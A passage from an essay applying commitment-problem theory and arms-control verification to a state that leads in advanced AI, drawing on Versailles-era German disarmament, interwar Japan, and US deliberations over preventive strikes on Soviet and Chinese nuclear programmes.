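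Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, whether or not it expects to be attacked. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where it could weaken Germany's ally Austria-Hungary without going to war. Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

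Fearon also describes a related problem, in which the thing in dispute is itself a source of military power, as the islands were for Finland. The third commitment problem in his article is the temptation to strike first when doing so brings a large advantage. Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism underlies all three.

### The same problem with advanced AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to a United States that might acquire powerful AI well before anyone else. Rivals could fear that it would use the technology to threaten their survival, and might take preventive action. The paper examines how Washington could credibly promise not to use AI that way.

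Penalties that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and more powerful, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and break the promise. The officials who made the promise may also leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest consider credible restraint difficult if everyone is certain that the advantage is coming. It becomes easier if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it, because the United States then has to reassure them only enough to keep them from starting a war.

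Their view that uncertainty can help has some general support. Most models of commitment problems assume that states know how power is about to shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption and has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this version, but the standard models predict too many. Estimates of how AI will affect military power are among the most uncertain of their kind, which gives governments a reason to wait, though a weaker one when waiting seems to risk everything.

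Nuclear weapons also make preventive war less attractive. If war reduces the declining state's payoff by 500 instead of 200, attacking now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 500 = 0, while one year of peace can be worth 100. The declining state may also have nuclear weapons, and its ability to retaliate would limit what a stronger rival could take from it later. Patell and Guest note that a decisive advantage would require AI to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which depends on demanding technical conditions. A preventive attack on a nuclear-armed AI leader therefore makes sense mainly to a government whose leaders expect AI to neutralize their nuclear deterrent, or expect to die in an AI accident.

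Fearon's model suggests two ways to avoid preventive war. A rising state may limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, much as European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. When the disputed object is itself a source of power, he finds that war occurs only if even the smallest possible transfer would shift the balance sharply. If states can trade it in small pieces, they can keep the balance steady. Chips are easy to divide this way, while a finished AI model is much harder to hand over in parts. Two states could place matching numbers of chips under inspection in stages, whereas a demand that one of them switch off all its chips at once would recreate the sharp shift that makes war possible.

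These models treat each state as a single rational actor, which Fearon adopts as a simplification. This assumption fits AI especially badly because companies own most of the chips, and those companies' owners may gain from a race whose risks fall mainly on everyone else.

### Striking on suspicion

Fearon's example takes the shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts result from a state's own military investments, which it could choose not to make. If rivals can see that choice perfectly, peace prevails, because a state that started to arm would face a preventive war before it finished. If they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

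A rational attacker needs stronger evidence when a mistaken strike would do it more harm. In the first row of the table, a strike brings an expected gain of 80 if the programme is real and a loss of 10 whether or not it is, so it is worthwhile if the attacker thinks there is at least a one in eight chance that the programme exists. For the industrial state feared to be risking extinction, the gain is 300 and the loss is 200, so the attacker would have to be at least two-thirds sure. Weak states are therefore in more danger of being attacked over weapons they don't have.

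The higher standard of proof protects a major industrial state from mistaken attacks, but it also weakens the benefit of transparency. In the model, transparency keeps the peace because the threat of preventive war is believable. If a coalition would not attack a nuclear power even after seeing everything it was doing, that power can build openly.

AI also makes it harder for rivals to see when a state has decided to arm. A missile factory is a distinct military investment, but a company may build a data centre to sell a chatbot, and its government can take over the same chips later. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for states, which want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

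### When inspection makes a state easier to attack

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse inspections that might ease suspicion. Inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal has to make cheating visible enough to deter it without giving the monitoring state too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

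In their model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 2, has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, and brings a gain of 100 if it succeeds. The attempt is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. Suppose also that the deal rewards compliance with 20, and that the arming state loses this reward if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds and the new weapons become known. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, cheating stops being attractive once the chance of losing the reward reaches 40 per cent. Successful attempts account for 10 percentage points of that, so inspectors must catch at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

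The monitoring state must also prefer the deal to a war in which it uses what its inspectors have learned. If the deal is worth 60 to it and a war without inspections would be worth 50, it has no reason to attack. But if inspections thorough enough to catch a third of attempts would raise the value of war to 65, it would attack, so the other state would be wise to refuse them.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 invasion. Most of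 the superpowers' agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor from outside.

According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as that from a change of leadership or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

The trade-off might be milder for a nuclear-armed state that leads in AI than it was for Iraq. Inspectors counting chips in a civilian data centre would learn nothing about where the state's missile submarines are, so the state could still retaliate. But learning what the chips are doing requires much closer access, which could expose trade secrets, military work and weaknesses that a rival could use for sabotage.

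Two of the model's simplifying assumptions fit AI poorly. Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful attempt to arm becomes known immediately, but a laboratory could keep a breakthrough secret for months. They also assume that monitoring may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, whereas an inspector could easily mistake permitted computing for a forbidden training run. If a coalition threatened to strike based on such reports, a state that complied fully might still be attacked, so it would have less reason to comply.

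## Germany and Japan between the wars

After the First World War the Allies spent more than seven years trying to disarm Germany with inspectors, ultimatums and troops. Germany could have rearmed quickly, because its army had marched home in good order and the factories of the Ruhr, its main industrial region, were undamaged.

Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, found that disarming Germany was never prominent among the Allies' war aims. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, traces the decision to disarm it largely to British electoral politics. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, was campaigning to abolish Britain's conscript army, and he could bring the troops home sooner if Germany had no large army. French leaders expected Germany to seek revenge whatever it signed, and valued disarmament mainly as one more way to keep it weak. Britain therefore wanted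 the controls to end once Germany had complied, while France wanted them to last.

### Disarming Germany, 1919–1922

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and abolished its General Staff. Germany could not have tanks, submarines, chemical weapons or an air force, and its navy could keep only 36 surface warships. It also had to keep soldiers and fortifications out of the Rhineland, defined as all German land west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide east of it. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied supreme commander, had proposed a limit on military spending, but the treaty did not include one, so Germany could spend freely on research. Its engineers later designed fast "pocket battleships" with heavy guns, because the treaty limited a ship's weight but not the size of its guns.

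The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission checked compliance on land. Its inspectors had the right to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. About 400 officers, with some 1,000 support staff, carried out 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927. The Germans had to destroy their surplus weapons while the inspectors watched, whereas United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s did much of the destruction themselves. Germany also had to pay for the inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* puts the upkeep of the army, navy and air commissions at just under 29 million gold marks in its notes, while Tanner gives a total of more than 38 million by 1924.

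The Allied inspectors never had a reliable initial count of German weapons. The treaty came into force late, and by then the German army had demobilised and disposed of many of its weapons with no Allied officer present. The two sides never agreed on how many had existed. The treaty also didn't define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted. TribLive's *What Arms Inspections Wrought* reports that the German government said its flamethrowers were for killing insects and its range finders for measuring the height of clouds. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on AI chips would also lack a reliable initial count if governments moved their chips before anyone had counted them.

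Germany disarmed slowly until May 1921, when the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless it accepted their demands at once. Germany accepted this London Ultimatum, visibly sped up its disarmament, and had carried out most of the terms by autumn. By spring 1922, according to newspaper figures that Tanner quotes, it had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million shells and mines, and more than 13,000 aircraft.

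The ultimatum is probably the clearest case between the wars of a threat forcing an industrial state to comply, but the conditions were unusually good. Allied troops were already on the Rhine, the Allied governments agreed on what they wanted, and Germany could not retaliate. Most of what Germany gave up was also of little immediate use to an army of 100,000 men.

### The Ruhr, 1923–1925

French and Belgian troops did occupy the Ruhr in 1923, but to collect reparations, the payments Germany owed for war damage. In 1921 the Allies had set the total at 132 billion gold marks, part of it payable in goods. Germany fell behind, and around the start of 1923 the Reparation Commission declared it in default on timber and coal deliveries, over the objection of the British member.

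On 11 January 1923 French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr, along with engineers who were to supervise the mines. The German government told miners, railwaymen and officials not to cooperate, and printed money to support those who stopped work. At first the occupiers got less coal than Germany had been delivering. They brought in their own railway staff and expelled well over 100,000 people from the occupied area. An estimated 137 civilians died.

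Passive resistance harmed Germany more than France. The mark was already losing value quickly, and by November one US dollar was worth 4.2 trillion marks. Gustav Stresemann, who became chancellor in August, called off the resistance in September. The mine owners then signed agreements to deliver coal, and the occupiers probably collected more than the operation cost them.

The occupation of the Ruhr also estranged France from Britain, and when the franc slumped in early 1924, the French government had to turn to foreign banks for help. The historian Stephen Schuker called his book about that crisis *The End of French Predominance in Europe* (1976). The Dawes Plan, which a committee led by an American banker drew up and the governments accepted in August 1924, lowered Germany's annual reparations payments for the first few years and arranged a large foreign loan to Germany. France had to accept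 new limits on its freedom to punish a default alone. Its last troops left the Ruhr in August 1925.

Military force can collect payment more easily than it can enforce disarmament. Soldiers can guard coal and load it onto trains, though the French still needed German miners to dig it. Disarmament requires a government to reveal the weapons it has hidden and refrain from building more, and soldiers guarding a mine can do little to make it do either. The occupation set disarmament back, because German officials would no longer work with inspection teams that included French or Belgian officers, and inspections nearly stopped for almost two years.

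The threat to occupy the Ruhr advanced disarmament in 1921, but the occupation itself halted it in 1923. The two cases are not quite comparable, because nobody in 1923 offered to withdraw the troops in return for disarmament. But the Allies relied on the same German officials to hand over coal, money and weapons, so when two Allied powers used force over coal, the Allies lost the officials' cooperation on disarmament.

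### Secret rearmament and the end of inspection

General Hans von Seeckt, who led the German army, was planning to evade the treaty as early as 1920. He trained the 100,000 men it allowed as the core of a much larger force. The Soviet Union, which was outside the Versailles system, had the space Germany needed and wanted German technology in return. The Germans worked on tanks and artillery at Kazan and on poison gas at Saratov, and they trained pilots at Lipetsk. The aircraft maker Junkers built planes in the Soviet Union, and the Krupp company made shells and grenades there. The army hid much of this from its own government, so German ministers could not have given the Allies a full account.

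Inside Germany, the inspectors came to depend on informers, who received up to 2.5 per cent of the value of anything they helped to find. In one Saxon factory, the inspectors discovered 600 hidden gun barrels. In the autumn of 1924, crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned the officers' cars.

A general inspection that began that year took five months and more than 2,000 visits, and found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. But according to *Germany's Rifle Stores*, a 1925 newspaper report, the commission charged that, with a few exceptions, German armament was as strong as it had been in 1922. The two findings are compatible, since a country can meet most clauses of a treaty and still make no progress on those that matter most. The Allies responded by keeping troops in part of the Rhineland past their scheduled withdrawal date.

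The Allies then lost interest in enforcement. In the Locarno treaties of 1925 Germany accepted its western borders and the demilitarised Rhineland, this time by negotiation, and Britain and Italy guaranteed them. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army had been making aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors a few weeks later, because they worried less about the violations than that Germany would ally itself with Moscow if they pressed it too hard. The commission's final report, which described hidden arms and police units trained as soldiers, stayed secret until a Belgian senator had parts of it published in 1933, as *Germany's Obligations* reported at the time.

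Historians still disagree about whether the inspections failed. A 1944 study cited by TribLive concluded that only a complete and prolonged occupation could have overcome German concealment. Tanner thinks that historians have exaggerated the secret army. It had no heavy weapons, and even with every illegally trained man called up, it would not have matched France's active forces alone. He takes the secret research and testing more seriously, because that work kept German industry abreast of new weapons. The inspectors could not remove Germany's ability to replace the arsenal they had taken away. They were long gone when Germany rearmed in earnest after Hitler took power in 1933. In 1935 Hitler openly reintroduced conscription, and Britain signed an agreement with him that allowed Germany a larger fleet than Versailles had.

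### The Rhineland, 1936

In April 1920 the German army entered the demilitarised zone to put down a workers' uprising, and France responded by occupying Frankfurt and several nearby towns until May. When Hitler sent troops into the zone on 7 March 1936, no country responded with force.

French intelligence put the German force in the Rhineland at 265,000 men because it counted the members of every Nazi party organisation in the area. Watt's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* gives the true number as about 35,000, including armed police. The French army had no plan for a quick, limited advance. Its chief, General Maurice Gamelin, could instead offer a partial mobilisation of some 750,000 men. The air force and navy said they could do nothing without general mobilisation, which ministers believed would ruin the economy. France had also spent billions on the Maginot Line, the fortifications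 along its north-eastern border, and the minister for war later said it would have been mad to march out in front of them.

The French cabinet was a caretaker government, with elections due that spring, and newspapers of the left and right opposed action. So did every London paper, from the left-wing *Daily Herald* to the right-wing *Morning Post*. Many Britons thought the Germans had a fair case. "After all they are only going into their own back garden," Lord Lothian told the French foreign minister. The British cabinet hoped that Hitler's offer of new peace pacts might lead to an agreement, and it had few forces available. In the staff talks that followed, Britain could promise two divisions within fifteen days of the outbreak of war. Meanwhile, the quarrel over League of Nations sanctions against Italy, which had invaded Abyssinia, had divided Britain and France and made Italy useless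 as a guarantor.

Each government wanted another to act first. Belgium waited for France to lead, Czechoslovakia urged France to act, and Poland's foreign minister promised to honour his country's alliance with France, confident that France would not ask him to. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, asked for an ultimatum to Germany but wanted Britain and the other guarantors to support it, and Britain suggested waiting for the League. Watt doubts that the League held France back. In his account, it gave the divided French cabinet a reason to postpone a decision that its generals did not want to take.

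#### Would force have worked?

Many accounts treat 1936 as the lost chance to stop Hitler easily. The U.S. Naval Institute (1955) called it perhaps the last crucial occasion when relatively little effort might have checked the Nazi drive. *Wehrmacht Units Occupy the Demilitarized Rhineland Zone* (German History in Documents and Images) says French troops could have halted the occupation quickly. Parker (1956), in *The First Capitulation*, argues that a large attack by the partly mobilised French army would probably have succeeded, since many German soldiers were poorly trained and the army had no trained reserves. He quotes General Alfred Jodl's evidence at the Nuremberg trials that "the French covering army alone could have blown us to pieces." However, Jodl was on trial for planning aggressive war, and making the German army of 1936 look harmless helped his defence.

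The behavior of German leaders at the time is better evidence. On 5 March Hitler lost his nerve and talked of cancelling the operation. About a week later, when German attachés in London put the chances of war at about even, the war minister wanted to pull the garrisons out of three towns near the border, but Hitler overruled him. Watt also writes that the troops had orders to withdraw if France acted.

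Other historians are less sure that force would have solved anything. Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders believed the balance of power had shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and used appeasement to gain time to rearm. This helps explain British caution, but it does not show that the leaders judged the balance correctly. In *From Hitler's Germany to Saddam's Iraq*, Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders feared war would leave behind an unstable order that few people regarded as legitimate. He also argues that an attack in the mid-1930s would not have spared the Allies the terrible losses that came later.

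Much depends on what the French would have done after they won. If they had gone home, Hitler might have kept his government, his factories and a stronger grievance, and could have tried again a year later. Staying would have meant repeating the Ruhr occupation against a stronger and more hostile Germany. Nobody can know whether a humiliation would have led the German generals to overthrow Hitler, though it might have.

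French troops could probably have cleared the Rhineland of German forces in 1936. The demand would have been narrow, and France could easily have checked whether Germany had complied. Keeping the zone open would have let France threaten Germany from the west whenever Hitler moved against Czechoslovakia or Poland. The German foreign minister told an American diplomat that Germany would do nothing active abroad until it had fortified the Rhineland and its neighbours saw that France could no longer march in at will. But clearing the Rhineland would not have stopped the army and air force from growing in the rest of Germany. To stop that growth, France would have had to renew the threat every year, and its leaders could not agree to make it in 1936.

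### Japan and the naval treaties

Japan accepted arms limits by negotiation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. It set lower limits for France and Italy. Japanese admirals had wanted 70 per cent of the American total and got 60. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are difficult to hide, so inspection was hardly necessary for them.

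Leaving the treaty would have meant a building race against a much richer country, so Japan's leaders did better by staying in as long as they feared that race more than they resented the ratio. Opinion turned against the limits after the 1930 London treaty extended them to smaller warships. Naval officers and nationalists accused the government of betraying the country's defences, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

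No government tried to hold Japan to the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty by force. Japan had a legal right to leave on two years' notice, and few people in Britain or America would have supported a war over a tonnage ratio. The treaty had also made such a war harder to fight, because the promise not to fortify the western Pacific, which had reassured Japan enough to sign, left the American navy without strong bases near Japan.

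### The oil embargo and the decision for war

American pressure on Japan became serious after Japan invaded China in 1937, and it was aimed at Japan's conquests rather than its navy. Japan bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. The United States tightened export controls, first on aviation fuel and then, in September 1940, on scrap metal. Japan signed an alliance with Germany and Italy that month.

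In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch did the same. Japan now needed permission to spend its frozen dollars on oil, and American officials never gave it, so oil sales stopped even though the order had not banned them. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended to cut off oil completely. Days earlier he had said publicly that cutting off oil sooner might have led Japan to invade the Dutch East Indies and started a war.

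Japan had stored enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. On 6 September its leaders agreed to prepare for war in case diplomacy failed, and in November they set a deadline. They offered to leave southern Indochina in exchange for oil. The United States replied on 26 November by calling on Japan to withdraw from all of Indochina and from China, where it had been fighting for more than four years. On 1 December the Japanese government decided on war, and six days later its aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

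#### Did the embargo cause the war?

The embargo probably determined only the timing of the war. Japan already meant to dominate East Asia, and on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, its leaders had decided to advance southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan's naval position was also about to worsen, because Congress had voted in 1940 for an enormous expansion of the American fleet. Japan's navy was about 70 per cent as strong as America's at the end of 1941, and its planners expected the figure to fall to around 30 per cent by 1944. Japan therefore faced the commitment problem that Fearon describes for a declining state.

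But in July Japan's leaders had accepted a risk of war without deciding to fight one. Some of them still preferred to attack the Soviet Union, and many naval officers doubted that Japan could win a long war against the United States. The embargo changed their calculation because every month of waiting now used up oil and weakened the navy. Without it, Japan might have waited into 1942. By then its leaders, who were counting partly on a German victory, would have known that the German army had failed to take Moscow. The embargo didn't create the conflict, but it probably prevented a delay in which Japan might have decided against attacking.

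The oil embargo hurt Japan badly but did not make it yield, even though Washington's threat was credible. No Japanese cabinet thought it could survive giving up China. Japan also had no assurance that yielding would end the pressure, because it would still have depended on American oil, and Washington could have cut off the supply again to press another demand. Japan could instead seize oil by force in the Dutch East Indies.

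### Disarmament by occupation

The Allies finally disarmed both countries in 1945, after a war that killed tens of millions of people. In Germany, their armies fought across the country until, as Tanner puts it, the German state and its armed forces ceased to exist. The Versailles inspectors had struggled with a hostile government that hid weapons from them, but after 1945 there was no German government to hide anything, and the occupiers could search the country's files and factories freely.

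Unlike Germany, Japan still had a large army at home that could have fought an invasion when its government surrendered in August 1945. The atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Soviet declaration of war and the blockade all pushed it towards surrender, and historians dispute how much each contributed. The Americans had demanded unconditional surrender, but their reply to Japan's peace offer implied that the emperor could stay for the time being, which gave Japan's leaders some of the assurance that had been missing in 1941. Coercion therefore allowed the occupiers to enter Japan without another battle, and Japanese commanders then disarmed their own troops on the emperor's orders.

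Neither route is open against a country that can destroy its enemies' cities with nuclear weapons. Even after 1945, occupation guaranteed disarmament only while it lasted. Japan's 1947 constitution, which the occupiers largely drafted, renounced war and armed forces. The 1951 peace treaty set no arms limits, so after the occupation ended in 1952, restraint depended on Japanese governments choosing to keep the constitution and relying on American protection.

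The victors soon wanted less disarmament than they had imposed. The United States had helped abolish the German army in 1945, but when the Korean War began in 1950, it needed soldiers in Europe and pressed for a new German army. In 1954, West Germany accepted limits on its weapons as one of the conditions for joining the Western alliance, and its allies supervised some of those limits until 1986.

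## Why no one attacked the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes

For four years after Japan surrendered, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No state has had a better chance to stop a large rival from building a dangerous weapon. American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union in those years and China's bomb programme in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials hinted at attacking China in 1969. Neither government attacked, and declassified records show many of the reasons.

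### Punishment without a veto

The United States first proposed an agreement with penalties. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the United Nations that June, the financier Bernard Baruch called for an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Baruch wanted punishment to be swift because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

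Removing the veto would have changed the law, but the other powers would still have had to fight the Soviet Union to punish it. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier draft with no such penalties, later wrote that the punishment clause added nothing to the treaty and almost guaranteed a Soviet refusal. Delegates who applauded the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

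Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith (1946), reported. Washington would give up its bombs only after controls were in place, while Moscow wanted a ban before it would discuss controls. The Soviet Union abstained when the American plan came to a vote in December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

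Dropping the punishment clause might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

### Russell's ultimatum

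The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the Soviet Union might accept such a plan if the alternative was war. According to *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins 1994), he proposed that the countries favouring international control form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten to attack if it refused. Russell told audiences in 1947 that Moscow would probably give way, and that if it did not, a war in the next year or two might be short because only one side would have atomic bombs.

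By May 1948 the Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Russell was no longer confident that a threat would be enough. He still endorsed it in a private letter, but added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He later denied having supported preventive war and then admitted it, and his readers argued about what he had meant. The article *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* defends him by arguing that he wanted the threat to prevent a war. His intention matters in judging him, but an ultimatum works only if the state issuing it is ready to fight. Russell accepted this in 1959, when he told an interviewer that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

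He also thought the demand was moderate, since the Soviet Union would give up its right to arm and make war but could remain socialist. American officials, however, thought effective atomic control would require the Soviet Union to open itself to outsiders so widely that its political system would have to start changing. If they were right, Stalin would have seen the inspectors as a danger to his rule, and even a believable threat of war might not have made him accept them.

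### Too few bombs and too many Soviet soldiers

The United States could not have carried out Russell's threat with much confidence. It had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, with only some 30 aircraft able to drop them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that if every bomb in the current war plan hit its target, the attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill some 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet government surrender, or to do much to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

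American planners also knew too little about the Soviet bomb programme to target it. They relied heavily on old maps and captured German photographs. In 1949 intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949. A government that waited for proof would have attacked too late to prevent the test, because the proof was its fallout. American and British weather aircraft collected the fallout on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not believe that the American monopoly was over, according to the Modern War Institute.

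The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret strategy review that a group led by Paul Nitze completed in April 1950, set out the official case against preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow give in. Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would wreck the countries the United States was trying to protect. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and many more people abroad would doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a stable peace afterwards. *NSC 68* allowed an exception only if a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin.

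Nitze's group also wrote that the United States was unwilling to use its lead in atomic weapons to frighten the Soviet Union into signing agreements. The group was arguing for a large and expensive military build-up, so it had some reason to make the alternatives look bad. But the Harmon committee had reached much the same military conclusion a year earlier, when the Soviet Union had no bomb.

Some senior Americans favoured attacking the Soviet Union. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the White House disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

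President Dwight Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously in private than in public. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, he wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. The following year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that he consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet arsenal grew too large. Eisenhower refused, and by the end of 1954 official policy ruled out preventive war. He doubted that victory would be worth having. In June 1954 he had asked officers what the civilised world would do with a starving, ungoverned territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

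### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

China was a much weaker target than the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it had no nuclear weapons and could not strike the United States, and its bomb programme depended on a few large plants. It had also quarrelled with the Soviet Union, which had withdrawn its help by 1960. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American records to trace what the US government considered doing about the programme.

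President John F. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would upset world politics to an "intolerable" degree. William Foster, his arms control director, recalled him wishing aloud that an anonymous aeroplane could destroy China's nuclear plants. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that such conversations were only talk. But Burr and Richelson show that officials commissioned military plans and looked for partners, and that Bundy himself led much of the effort. Historians still disagree about how close Kennedy was to approving an attack.

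In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs reported on ways to make China sign a nuclear test ban, ranging from propaganda and blockade to air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who had a reputation for favouring bombing, forwarded the report with the comment that overt force was unrealistic. China might retaliate, and even if it signed under pressure, it might not keep the treaty. Soviet support might determine whether force led to a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender.

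In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because those who lacked them shouted the loudest. He could hardly have helped the Americans attack another Communist state while he was still trying to repair relations with it. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

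Washington then considered acting without Moscow. That September Kennedy's advisers discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief and the president's son. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would simply shoot down the planes. Having approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, he did not want another operation that relied more on hope than on a realistic appraisal. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

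### The decision to wait

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, wrote the first detailed analysis outside the military of what an attack on China's nuclear plants would achieve. He judged that destroying them would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not know where all the important sites were, and a successful attack would delay the programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

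Johnson also thought other countries might accept an attack if China was openly flouting worldwide arms-control agreements on nuclear weapons. But such agreements would take years to negotiate, and by then China would probably have tested a bomb and become an established nuclear power. France would probably not sign them, and without France the Soviet Union would not support singling out China.

Johnson's earlier studies had already weakened the case for taking these risks. He had argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to it. He expected Chinese leaders to use the bomb for prestige and to deter attack. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that losing even two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a comparable loss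 would hurt China. Rathjens also thought that Johnson had given too little weight to how an attack would discourage other countries from building bombs.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb rather than mount an unprovoked attack alone. They kept open the option of attacking the nuclear plants if war with China broke out for other reasons, and they agreed to approach Moscow once more. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that a Chinese bomb was of no importance to either country. Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace, though Burr and Richelson doubt that anyone can say how much this mattered.

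China tested its bomb on 16 October. The fallout contained uranium, which astonished American analysts. For years they had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they believed they had found at Baotou. Baotou had no such reactor, and the uranium had come from a plant at Lanzhou that they had described as behind schedule. A raid on Baotou, the site Kennedy had discussed with Chiang, might have killed many people and still left China with the material for its first bomb.

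Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's programme would have done far more harm than good, and that those who predicted that China would be cautious were right. But China's bomb did have some of the effects Kennedy's advisers feared. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan followed with its own programme.

### Moscow's turn in 1969

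Five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union was considering an attack. Its troops fought Chinese soldiers on the Ussuri River in March 1969 and again on the border of Xinjiang in August. A few days after the August clash, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear plants. Soviet officials also sounded out other Communist parties. President Richard Nixon had already told his advisers that letting China be crushed would harm American interests, and his government made its concern public in September.

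The threats frightened the Chinese leadership, which dispersed from Beijing that October, and probably helped to bring China back to talks on the border. Premier Alexei Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and formal negotiations began the next month. But China went on building nuclear weapons, and tested two more that September. Moscow had asked for talks, which China could agree to without giving up much, and had not made ending the nuclear programme a condition of peace. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow ever intended to attack. An attack would have hit a state that already had a few nuclear weapons, and the United States was unwilling to help.

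### When the Soviet Union broke its treaties

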